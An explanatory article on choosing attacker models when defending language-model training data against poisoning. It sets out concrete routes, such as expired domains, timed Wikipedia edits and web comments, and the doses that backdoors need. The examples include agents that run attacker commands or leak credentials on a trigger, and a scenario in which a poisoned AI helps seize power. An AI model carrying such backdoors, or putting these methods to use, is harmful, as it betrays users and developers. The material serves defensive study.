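# Choosing how strong an attacker to assume when defending training data against poisoning

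## What an attacker model is and why its strength matters

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. The attacker doesn't need to break into the developer's computers. The developer collects the bad examples along with the good ones, trains on both, and releases a model that has learned something the attacker wanted.

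The first known poisoning attack dates from 2006 and targeted software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Attacks have also happened outside the laboratory, against systems that kept updating on whatever strangers sent them. Vassilev and colleagues record several attempts to corrupt Gmail's spam filter with millions of emails, and the case of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took down in 2016 after less than 24 hours on Twitter.

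Bad data can also arise without an attacker. Generative models may deteriorate when they train on text that earlier models produced, which researchers call model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) points out that poisoning differs because someone crafts the samples according to a strategy. This matters to a defender because a person with a goal can study the defense and evade it.

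Anyone who defends training data has to make assumptions about the attacker. An attacker model, which security researchers more often call a "threat model", states those assumptions: what the attacker wants, what they know, what they can change, and how much of it. Developers who never write these assumptions down still make them. For example, a developer who relies on a spam filter to keep out poisoned data assumes that poisoned data looks like spam.

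### Where data enters a large model

A large language model goes through several stages of training, and different people can reach the data at each.

In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Most of the text comes from the public web, and the largest collections run to trillions of tokens, far more than anyone could check. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) observe in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that anyone can edit Wikipedia, post on Reddit or fill a website with text of their choosing. That text may never reach the training set, because crawlers miss pages, extraction software drops parts of them, and quality filters discard much of what remains. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who posts comments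 on other people's websites, and they therefore treat whether a comment reaches the training set as a matter of chance. The inclusion probability is the chance that an item an attacker tries to place ends up in the final training set.

Fine-tuning uses a far smaller set of examples, typically requests paired with good answers, to turn the text predictor into an assistant. Outside contractors often supply these examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that adversaries could infiltrate such contractors, but that the feasibility of this is less well studied than the feasibility of poisoning the web. Other developers download a dataset from a public repository. *PoisonForge* (2026) studies that case and assumes the attacker controls about 1% of the examples, which can be just ten pairs in a small dataset.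 Downloading a model carries a similar risk. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trained to betray* how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can make coding agents run an attacker's code.

Human feedback is another source of training data. People rate or compare the model's answers, and the developer trains the model toward the answers they prefer. Some are paid annotators, and others are ordinary users clicking a thumbs-up. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who, like any other user, could only write prompts and vote on the model's own responses. Hundreds of interactions were enough to shift what the model told all users.

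Zhang and colleagues argued that access to the later stages of training makes attacks more potent but is harder to get, because developers check and curate those datasets heavily. That seems right for a dataset written in-house, but it does not hold for a developer who trains on raw user votes, since Hillel and colleagues' attacker reached a late stage by voting as an ordinary user.

### Goal, knowledge, access and budget

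The goal is the change the attacker wants to cause in the model. Knowledge is what the attacker knows about the training data, the model and the defenses. Access is what the attacker can alter, for example web pages but not fine-tuning examples, or votes but not answers. The poisoning budget is the maximum number of items, tokens or contributors that the defender assumes the attacker controls.

The attacker's knowledge is the hardest of these to pin down, and researchers' assumptions about it vary widely. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, gave their attacker no information about the model's architecture, the rest of the training data or how the developer would deploy the result. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, went to the other extreme and assumed an attacker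 who knows the full dataset, the order of the examples and the model's parameters at every step of training. Hardly anyone outside the developer's own staff could know all that. Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers study such all-knowing ("white-box") attackers mainly to test a system against the worst case. Assuming a more knowledgeable attacker is also practical, because a defender can count the people with write access to a dataset but can hardly establish what a stranger knows. Graf and colleagues point out that developers who publish their data sources and filtering tools have already given away much of this information.

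Budgets come in different units, which makes studies awkward to compare. Zhang and colleagues mostly allowed their attacker 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, or a billion tokens in every trillion. Souly and colleagues fixed a number of documents instead. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, count the examples by which the poisoned dataset differs from the clean one. Four of the attackers look like this side by side:

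| Study | Goal | Knowledge | Access | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graf and colleagues | Steer the model's claims, or degrade it | Public filtering tools, but not which pages the crawler will take | Comments on public web pages | 0.001% to 0.1% of pretraining tokens in the training tests |
| Hu and colleagues | Make an agent run a malicious command | Nothing about the training recipe | New documents in the pretraining corpus | At most 0.1% of pretraining tokens |
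| Hillel and colleagues | Plant false claims or insecure code | What an ordinary user can see | Prompts and votes | Hundreds of interactions |
| Ghitu and Wicker | Change any output, or force a named harmful one | Architecture, dataset, training order and settings | Any example in the dataset | A fixed number of examples, up to 0.5% of the dataset in one test |

Ghitu and Wicker's attacker knows the most and has the fewest restrictions, but stopping it on a fine-tuning set does nothing to stop attacks through comments on the web. Hillel's attacker has the least access and still changes the model for everyone. "Strong" and "weak" are useful shorthand, but in practice an attacker model can be too strong in one part and too weak in another.

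### Backdoors, belief manipulation and loss of quality

The goal deserves a closer look, because it largely decides whether the developer will notice the attack.

A backdoor is a learned behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Hu and colleagues trained models from scratch on a corpus with 0.1% poison, then fine-tuned them on clean data to make agents that operate a computer by typed commands. When the trigger was present, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts. Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of samples. At the largest size, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model, so ordinary capability testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

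In the same experiment, Hu and colleagues showed that a backdoor can work without the attacker controlling inputs at deployment. Their trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which the victim's own requests supplied. This contradicts a common assumption, stated by Vassilev and colleagues in 2025, that backdoor attacks need control over those inputs as well as the training data, since somebody has to supply the trigger. When Hu and colleagues instead used a rare string that the attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it, the success rate was only 10.5%. A defender who dismissed backdoors because outsiders cannot reach the deployed system would have missed the more effective version.

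Belief manipulation shifts a model's claims or preferences on a topic for every user who asks, without needing a trigger. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, tried to make models favor one brand of printer over another, or name the wrong river as the longer of two. In a more serious case, described in AIhub's *What is AI poisoning?* (2025), medical misinformation amounting to 0.001% of the training tokens made models more likely to spread harmful errors. General tests can miss this kind of poisoning too. In one experiment, Hillel and colleagues assumed a stronger attacker than their ordinary user and wrote poisoned examples directly into the feedback data, making up 10% of its 2,000 examples. The model then chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice trials, while its score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

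The remaining goal is to make a model worse at everything. Poison Fountain, a campaign Futurism reported on, has this goal, and its organizers want AI companies' web crawlers to collect data that sabotages the companies' models. Vassilev and colleagues note that standard performance measures usually reveal such an attack, because it works by lowering those measures. The developer will probably find out before users do, though perhaps only after paying for the training run.

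Papers do not always make these distinctions in the same way. Several study "denial of service", in which a model produces gibberish after a trigger phrase. The output is worthless, but the behavior stays hidden until the phrase appears, so for a defender it is a backdoor.

### Worst cases and ordinary noise

Filters and tests can show that a defense has worked against the attacks somebody tried. A certificate is stronger because it proves that an output cannot change, or cannot become a named harmful output, under a given poisoning budget. Ghitu and Wicker illustrate the idea with an assistant that prepares a bank transfer. The user would see, next to each part of the instruction, the smallest number of training examples an attacker would have had to change to alter that part. The proof covers every attack within the budget, including those not yet invented. It does not cover attacks that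 exceed the budget or show whether real attackers stay within it.

Ghitu and Wicker's method takes a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data. Its proof assumes that a single bad example gives the attacker complete control of one model's vote. Real poison is probably much less efficient than that, but the proof has to assume the worst case for its guarantee to cover every attack.

A benign noise assumption, by contrast, holds that the data contains mistakes but nobody planted them. Such mistakes are common. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) attributes errors in human preference data to difficult annotation tasks, a shortage of experts and systematic differences between annotators. These errors can be skewed in one direction and can do harm, but they aren't targeted to do the most harm.

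The same error rate can do much more harm when an attacker chooses where the errors fall. Suppose a fine-tuning set has 100,000 examples, 200 of them about a particular medicine, and 1% of the set is wrong. If the 1,000 errors fall at random, about two will concern the medicine, and the other 198 examples about it will outweigh them. If an attacker chooses which 1,000 examples to corrupt, they can rewrite all 200 and still corrupt 800 others.

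### Two ways to misjudge the attacker

Assuming too strong an attacker has certain and immediate drawbacks. Vassilev and colleagues mention training methods that offer some protection against poisoning by limiting the influence of any single example, but the resulting models may be less accurate. Ghitu and Wicker's voting scheme adds little computation to training but a great deal to every answer. Sosnin and colleagues have been able to compute the exact worst case for an all-knowing attacker only for small, linear models. Other methods need less computation, but their bounds can be so cautious that they guarantee nothing useful. If the assumed attacker can replace the whole dataset, no defense is possible.

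The defender can also assume too weak an attacker. This does no harm until somebody exploits it. The defense then fails where the attacker chose to strike, and the tests that might have caught the failure rest on the same mistaken assumption. Repair is expensive because removing poison from pretraining may mean training the model again from scratch. The severity of the harm depends on the attacker's goal. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes one of the more severe scenarios, in which an attacker instills a secret loyalty in an advanced AI system and the system later helps that attacker seize power. This scenario is speculative, but leaving it out of the attacker model is still a decision about it.

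A defender can make both mistakes at once. Zhang and colleagues used a poisoning budget of 0.1%. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, the size on which Souly and colleagues trained their largest model, that budget would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents at 1,680 tokens each, the average length of a poisoned document in Souly's experiments. Yet Souly and colleagues planted a working backdoor with 250 documents. Zhang and colleagues had offered 0.1% as an allowance for the attacker, not as the required dose, which is the amount of poison that must be in the training set for a given harm to occur. A defender who confused the two would have looked for an organization able to push 155,000 documents through a crawler and several filters, when one person with a few hundred pages might be enough.

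The comparison has limits. The 250-document backdoor only made models produce gibberish, and Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviors. Anthropic also argues that attackers' main difficulty was always getting material into the training set, rather than the number of documents needed, and that an attacker sure of placing one page could always make that page longer.

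That is a good reason to begin with access. The defender first finds out who can put data into each stage of training, and how likely that data is to survive. The defender then estimates how much poisoned data each harm would require, which shows which of those people could plausibly cause it. Translating the attacker into a formal noise model, the mathematical description on which any guarantee depends, is worthwhile only after these steps. The defender can then work out how much more data and computation a stronger adversary would require, and how much accuracy and certified budget would be lost, and compare this with the damage that follows if corruption assumed to be random or weak turns out to be neither. After making this comparison, the defender chooses an attacker model and writes down the reasons.

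## Finding out who can put data into the training set

The first step is to list everything that goes into the model and who can change each item. The EU's AI Act already requires part of this, since companies that release general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the kinds of source the summary must cover, including public datasets, private datasets, data scraped from websites, user data and synthetic data generated by AI models. Companies that scrape the web must also list the top 10% of the domains they used, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

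These summaries are too coarse to base a defense on. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an assessment of 80 of them, found vague and missing information. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives a single set of disclosures for the model and all its later releases. Even a complete summary would list only where the data came from, and a defender needs to know who could have altered it before it reached the training set. For example, a company blog counts as one domain in such a list, but the people who can put text on it include staff, commenters and, if the company lets its domain name lapse, whoever buys it next.

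| Source | Who can change it | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets published as lists of web addresses | Whoever owns each address when the developer downloads from it | A check that the file is still the original |
| Wikipedia snapshots | Any editor | Other editors, if they undo the change in time |
| Ordinary web pages | The site's owner, and anyone who can comment | The crawler's choice of pages, text extraction, filters |
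| Public code | Anyone with an account on a code-hosting site | Filters for code |
| Purchased fine-tuning examples | Contractors and their staff | The developer's reviewers |
| Votes and conversations | Any user | Abuse detection, and the developer's selection of feedback |

The inclusion probability depends on the right-hand column, which is the harder one to fill in. A developer can measure this probability by adding harmless marked items at the start of its own pipeline and counting how many reach the training set. Outside researchers can't do that with a commercial pipeline, so they have worked with public datasets and open filtering tools.

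### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could modify the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether anyone really could, and found two ways to do it.

Publishers of large image datasets often distribute a list of web addresses and captions, because storing billions of images is expensive and copyright may forbid it. Each developer then downloads the images, perhaps years later. By then, some of the domains have expired and anyone can buy them. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, since the publisher and the developer see different content at the same address. At 2023 prices, about $60 a year would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular datasets. New datasets had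 the same problem, because domains can expire during collection. COYO-700M took almost a year to collect, and on the day of its release $1,000 was enough to buy domains hosting 0.1% of it.

An attacker of this kind needs little luck, because everyone who downloads the list after the purchase receives the attacker's images. To estimate how many people this would affect, Carlini and colleagues bought some of the expired domains, served no images from them and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They found no signs that anyone had already tried this. In the two datasets they examined, the only domain that fitted the pattern belonged to a speculator showing advertisements.

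The second route for an attacker was Wikipedia, which forbids crawling of the live site and publishes snapshots twice a month. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit that is still live when the snapshot is taken stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could time edits to get them into a snapshot, because the snapshot process moved through the articles in a predictable order. They could usually estimate when it would reach a given article to within about half an hour, and roughly a third of the reversions they studied took more than an hour. From these measurements, they estimated that an attacker could have modified 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in time for a snapshot.

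Carlini and colleagues made no edits to test this estimate, and they concede that rate limits and bans would probably keep an attacker from poisoning 6.5% of English Wikipedia in practice. But the estimate allows the attacker only one attempt per article. An attacker may well be able to poison any particular article they care about, though it would be a mistake to plan for 6.5% of Wikipedia to be poisoned. Of the 35 other languages they checked, 22 were easier to poison than English, and in the most exposed one an attacker could have modified 25.3% of the articles.

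Some of this no longer works. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the image datasets began to publish cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that stop matching if a file changes at all, and the most popular download tool can now check them. A developer who turns the check on is safe from swapped images but loses a lot of data, because the check also rejects images that websites have only resized or recompressed. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no image hashes.

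For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed adding articles to each snapshot in random order, or holding the snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before release. By their estimate, volunteers revert 50% of vandalism within five minutes and about 90% within a day. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots. A developer who trains on the snapshots should find out how they are made now, or apply the one-day delay and corrections itself.

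### Following a comment into the training set

Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining collection. Nearly all the rest comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that releases a new crawl of the web about once a month. Graf and colleagues estimated how much of that material an attacker could reach by posting comments. They split the probability of inclusion in the training set into stages and measured each one.

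They began with 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl and looked for comment sections. In their own copies of the pages that had them, they replaced existing comments with poisoned ones, which averaged 37.5 words. Then they ran the pages through the kinds of extraction and filtering tools that Dolma 3's developers use. Starting from a million crawled pages, their rates work out like this:

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
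|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition, symbols and blocked sites | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of what reaches them. Multiplying all the stages in the chain gives about 0.13%, slightly lower than the 0.15% Graf and colleagues give in their introduction. That is small, but it is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067%.

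The 0.13% is a share of all crawled pages, and most of those drop out because they have no comments, so an attacker would not target them. If a comment is already on a page when Common Crawl fetches it, its chance of reaching the training set is 71.9% times 5.5%, or about 4%. A defender who took 0.13% as the survival rate of a posted comment would therefore underestimate it about thirtyfold. However, the sample included only pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, so neither figure accounts for the chance that the crawler never returns after the comment is posted, which would lower the survival rate.

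In a larger count of pages with comment systems, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 of 372,883 (23%) let people post without an account. If the attacker can use only those pages, and they survive filtering at the same rate as the others, the 0.13% falls to about 0.03%. An attacker willing to register accounts does not have this limit, so the defender has to decide which attacker to assume.

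The filters catch poisoned comments hardly more often than ordinary ones. Pages passed 5.5% of the time with poisoned comments and 7.2% of the time with their natural comments, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not regard as significant. The filters score whole documents, so a few dozen words barely change a page's score, and a comment's survival depends mostly on the rest of the page. This would also explain why survival did not significantly improve when Graf and colleagues had a language model revise the poisoned comments over several rounds, with feedback on earlier attempts. The filters offer little protection against a deliberate attacker, but the attacker can't do much to get past them more often, beyond choosing better pages.

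Some developers have a language model rephrase web text into cleaner prose before training on it, which removes some kinds of poison more often than others. Graf and colleagues tested this on 257 to 310 poisoned documents of each type. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of the documents. Random characters, the payload of a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, survived in 1.2%. The trigger for a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers survived in 6.7%, even though the harmful content usually did. So a developer who rewrites its data needs a separate inclusion probability for each harm, with a higher one for belief manipulation than for these backdoors. A trigger that looks like normal text, such as the file path in Hu and colleagues' experiment, might survive more often than the artificial strings did.

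Advertisements almost never get an attacker's text into the training set, though they look easier to use than comments because anyone can pay to put words on thousands of sites at once. A web page usually holds an empty slot for the advertisement, which a script fills when somebody opens the page in a browser. Common Crawl saves pages without running their scripts. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in its archive and found that 92.9% were empty placeholders and none held a text advertisement. They then loaded 10,000 pages with software that does run scripts. Three quarters of the slots now held a frame from another site, whose text the crawler doesn't collect with the page. A few slots contained readable text, but it was Google's own topic suggestions or stray code, and none of it came from an advertiser. Sponsored articles are different because the publisher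 puts them into the page itself, and the study didn't cover them.

All these rates come from one open pipeline and simulated comments. Graf and colleagues didn't post on live sites because that could have harmed the people who run them. They therefore couldn't measure how often moderators or anti-bot systems would have blocked the comments, so their estimate is probably too high. Commercial developers use their own crawlers and filters, so the rates for their data could be higher or lower.

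### How much the pipeline matters

Campaigners against AI have unintentionally provided a way to find out who can put data into a training set. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of tools that website owners use against AI crawlers. One is Poison Fountain, whose text and code look normal but contain deliberate errors. Another is Nepenthes, a "tarpit" that leads crawlers through an endless maze of nonsense pages.

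In tests on reproductions of the pipelines behind three public datasets, 50.8% of Poison Fountain's text survived C4's filters, 13.0% survived FineWeb's, and 0.1% survived DCLM's. The same documents were about 500 times more likely to get through C4's pipeline than DCLM's, so a defender who uses Graf's 5.5% without testing their own filters could be badly wrong. None of the three pipelines removed the text for being false. Most of the removals came from a rule that rejects documents in which too many "words" contain no letters, and that rule discarded genuine technical documentation even more often.

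The filtering pipeline behind StarCoder2, a model for writing software, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain code, almost the same share as ordinary code from GitHub (95.0%), even though annotators found defects in 66.5% of the Poison Fountain code they checked. These rates only measure whether code survives filtering once it is in public repositories, and somebody would first have to upload it there.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, unlike Graf and colleagues, also compared a simulation with a finished dataset. In their reproduction of FineWeb's pipeline, 3.0% of the archived Nepenthes maze pages survived. They then searched a part of the real FineWeb that draws on two crawls. Common Crawl had captured 36 maze pages in those crawls, so a 3% survival rate predicts about one page, and they found one. One page is weak evidence, but it is some reason to think that simulated pipelines are not wildly inaccurate.

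Several of the tools failed earlier, at the crawling stage. Common Crawl stored tool output from only three of the eight addresses that campaigners had publicised, a total of 564 distinct documents in the first half of 2026. Of the others, one site blocked AI crawlers, one answered every request with a rate-limit message, and one relied on scripts that Common Crawl doesn't run. A realistic estimate of inclusion has to account for crawling, which Graf's figures leave out.

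### Propaganda in the crawl

Governments can publish far more than campaigners do. In April 2026 the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit that searched Common Crawl for the websites of known influence operations. The biggest network it looked at was Pravda, a group of sites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. The archive held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

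Pravda's presence in the archive has grown very fast from almost nothing, but it is still a tiny share of an archive that adds roughly two billion pages with each crawl. The archived pages are also a small part of what the network produces. Nelly P. (2026), in *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset*, counted 2.4 million articles on the English site and 15 million across the network by late October 2026. A small share of the archive can still matter on a subject that few others write about.

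DFRLab tried to find out which archived material had entered a training set by giving Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, the opening of a known article and checking whether the model continued it word for word. The test was inconclusive for Pravda because the network published most of its articles after the model's knowledge cutoff of December 2023. Older material gave mixed results. The model completed almost verbatim a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. But DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from a news site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

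DFRLab concludes from the Doppelgänger result that archiving a page does not guarantee its inclusion in training data. That is surely right, given how much the filters discard, but this test is weak evidence for it. Models tend to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, so Meta could have trained on each of those pages once and produced a model that can't recite any of them. A successful recitation is much better evidence, though it shows only that the model trained on some copy of the text, possibly from a different site.

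Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms that spreads state media under other names, ran into the same obstacle as the advertisers. Its sites use scripts to load their articles, so Common Crawl archived the pages without the article text, and Llama showed no sign of having been trained on it. Press releases on the same sites load without scripts, and Llama completed one from a Chinese state broadcaster almost word for word. The articles were left out only because Common Crawl doesn't run scripts, so a developer whose own crawler does could well collect them.

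None of this shows what the publishers intended. RT may have written its article only for human readers, and it got into the model anyway. DFRLab thinks Pravda is almost certainly meant to shape language models' answers. Nelly P. notes that other researchers argue chatbots cite such sites because credible information on obscure topics is missing. Chatbots that search the web can also repeat propaganda they never trained on. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) describes a test of two models on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Both models repeated contested or false Kremlin claims in about 70% of their answers. The study attributes this to live search, so answers like these are poor evidence of poisoned training data.

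Sometimes there is good evidence that someone intends to get data into a training set, but no evidence that they did. Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, reported for Bloomberg on leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under American and European sanctions. One plan, aimed at Germany, included a target of "training" six AI platforms a month with edited articles. European officials and researchers believed the files were genuine, and Bloomberg confirmed from internet records that 42 websites shown in them had existed. But we can't tell from a target in a planning document whether the articles reached a training set. Gault (2026), in *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, describes an Israeli-funded effort to influence chatbots through the pages they find when they search, which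 requires no access to training.

The leaked plans give a defender reason to include in the attacker model a well-funded organisation that wants to manipulate beliefs. They don't help estimate how much of the organisation's material would get through the data pipeline, so the defender still has to measure that.

### Contractors and users

There is much less evidence about the later stages of training. Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency*, a 2024 proposal for how developers should document their data, treats data purchased from data workers and data from users as separate types, each with its own documentation needs. No one seems to have published measurements like Graf's for either type. Researchers have not established what share of deliberately bad examples gets past a developer's reviewers, or what share of malicious votes gets past abuse detection.

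The inclusion probability is probably high for data from contractors. A developer buys fine-tuning examples in order to use them, so no crawler can miss them and perhaps no automatic filter discards most of them. The developer is protected instead by the contractors' names and contracts, which make an attack riskier for whoever attempts it, and by reviewers, who can read a few thousand examples but not the whole web. Reviewers will notice gibberish but may well miss a plausible falsehood or a subtle flaw in a program, and using a language model as the reviewer doesn't obviously solve this. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues had six language models look for the defects in Poison Fountain's output, agreement between the models and the human annotators was far lower than agreement among the annotators.

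The inventory should list the supplier, any subcontractors, and everyone who can edit the files between delivery and training. To estimate what share of errors reviewers catch, the developer can have a trusted colleague slip harmless errors into a delivery, count how many the reviewers find, and remove the rest before training. This takes little effort, and the result is specific to the people and procedures the developer relies on.

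When a developer trains on user feedback, anyone with an account can contribute data. A developer can't infer from Hillel and colleagues' simulated attack how many of an attacker's votes would reach training on a real service. The developer may use only a sample of its feedback, discard votes from new accounts, or have so many honest votes on the same subject that the attacker's make no difference. One person can easily cast hundreds of votes but would find it harder to run hundreds of convincing accounts, so an attacker's budget for this source makes more sense in accounts than in votes. Synthetic expansion, in which a developer has a model write variations on collected examples, can also turn one contributed item into several training examples, about three on average in the system that Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied in *Rapid Poison*.

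## Estimating how much poison each kind of harm needs

Whether someone who can write to the training set could do any damage depends on how much poison their goal requires. Making a model produce gibberish after a secret phrase takes far less poison than making it worse at everything.

For each harm, the defender needs to know whether the attacker must poison a fixed number of documents or a fixed fraction of the training data. Suppose 250 documents are enough to cause some harm in a model trained on 10 billion tokens, and the developer's next model trains on 100 billion. If the number is fixed, 250 documents will still be enough, and the attacker will have more places to put them. If the fraction is fixed, the attacker will need 2,500. Either is plausible before testing, because extra clean data could dilute the poison, but larger models learn more from each example, and developers usually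 increase model size and data together.

### From percentages to document counts

Zhang and colleagues measured poison as a fraction of the pretraining data. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then fine-tuned them into chatbots on clean data. With poison at 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after fine-tuning: a trigger that made the model produce gibberish, a trigger that made it repeat its own (possibly confidential) prompt, and belief manipulation. The fourth attack, a trigger meant to unlock harmful answers (often called jailbreaking), did not make the finished models measurably less safe. It often made them incoherent, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models were too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. This failure is therefore poor evidence that a more capable model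 would resist the attack.

The experiment tested for a minimum dose only with the gibberish attack, training new models with ten times less poison at each step. The lowest rate that clearly worked was 0.001%. For the other goals, the minimum could be far below 0.1%. Because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.001% was always a million tokens, and the experiment couldn't show whether an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned tokens or a fixed fraction of the training data.

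Souly and colleagues designed their experiments to tell the two apart. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the amount that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They tested each of these eight set-ups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents placed at random positions, and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

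The backdoor made models produce gibberish when they saw a trigger. The experiment measured its effect by having each model continue ordinary texts with and without the trigger, then comparing the perplexity of the results, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, it worked at every model size, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. If the attack required a fixed fraction of the training data, the largest model should have needed more than 20 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest.

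Comparing models of different sizes has a weakness, because the larger models also had more capacity to learn from each document, which could have cancelled out the dilution. The runs with half and double the data are a better test, since they change the amount of clean data but not the model. The number of poisoned documents decided the outcome in those runs too, but they cover only a fourfold range of clean data. Souly and colleagues also resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen.

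The two studies' results on gibberish nearly agree when the poison is counted in tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that a million tokens clearly worked and 100,000 did not. Souly and colleagues succeeded with 420,000 tokens and failed with roughly 168,000 (100 documents). The threshold in both studies could lie between 168,000 and 420,000 tokens.

It isn't clear, though, whether to count the dose in tokens or documents, because Souly and colleagues did not test how document length affects it. This matters for an estimate by Graf and colleagues, who divided the figure of 250 documents by the inclusion probability and concluded that an attacker would have to post comments on between 100,000 and a million web pages. If their short comments are about 50 tokens each, 250 of them would contain 12,500 tokens, or 3% of what Souly and colleagues used. Perhaps that would be enough, but neither study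 tested it. A defender should record the dose in both units and remember that the evidence covers only documents of a certain length.

### Doses in fine-tuning

The evidence that an attack needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned examples, rather than a fixed share of the data, is stronger for fine-tuning, where experiments need little enough compute that researchers can vary the amount of clean data a hundredfold. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

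They got the same result with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to answer in German after a trigger. Success passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples, 10,000 or 100,000. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. The curve they fitted to these results was

success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*β*)

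where *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* is the number of poisoned examples. With no poison the exponent is 1 and the success rate is 2/*n*, which is practically zero. Each poisoned example multiplies the exponent by 0.9, so it shrinks towards zero and the success rate climbs towards 100%. Solving for *β* shows that the dose grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of *n*, which is extremely slow. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the dose for 80% success by about a sixth. Souly and colleagues warn that other equations could fit the same data, so the curve is not a law to extrapolate from, but it gives a fair idea of how little the clean data mattered.

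Training settings mattered more. The learning rate controls how much each update changes the model, and lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples the German backdoor needed from 20 to 90. A developer can therefore change that number without touching the data, though a lower learning rate also slows all other learning.

A more harmful behavior also seems to need a roughly fixed number of poisoned examples, but a larger one. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to act as an agent that sends the user's credentials to an attacker once the system date reaches a certain year. In 161 training runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples and became common from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples, rather than their share of the data, predicted success. The amount of clean data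 varied only fourfold, however, so this is a narrower test than the one on GPT-3.5-turbo. The model and training method also differed, so the gap between 90 examples and 750 doesn't measure how much harder the behavior was to learn.

Near the threshold, results also depended heavily on chance. In one set-up, Pallakonda and colleagues repeated the training with four random seeds, and the attack's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%, so a developer learns very little from testing a dose once and seeing the attack fail.

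### What further training removes

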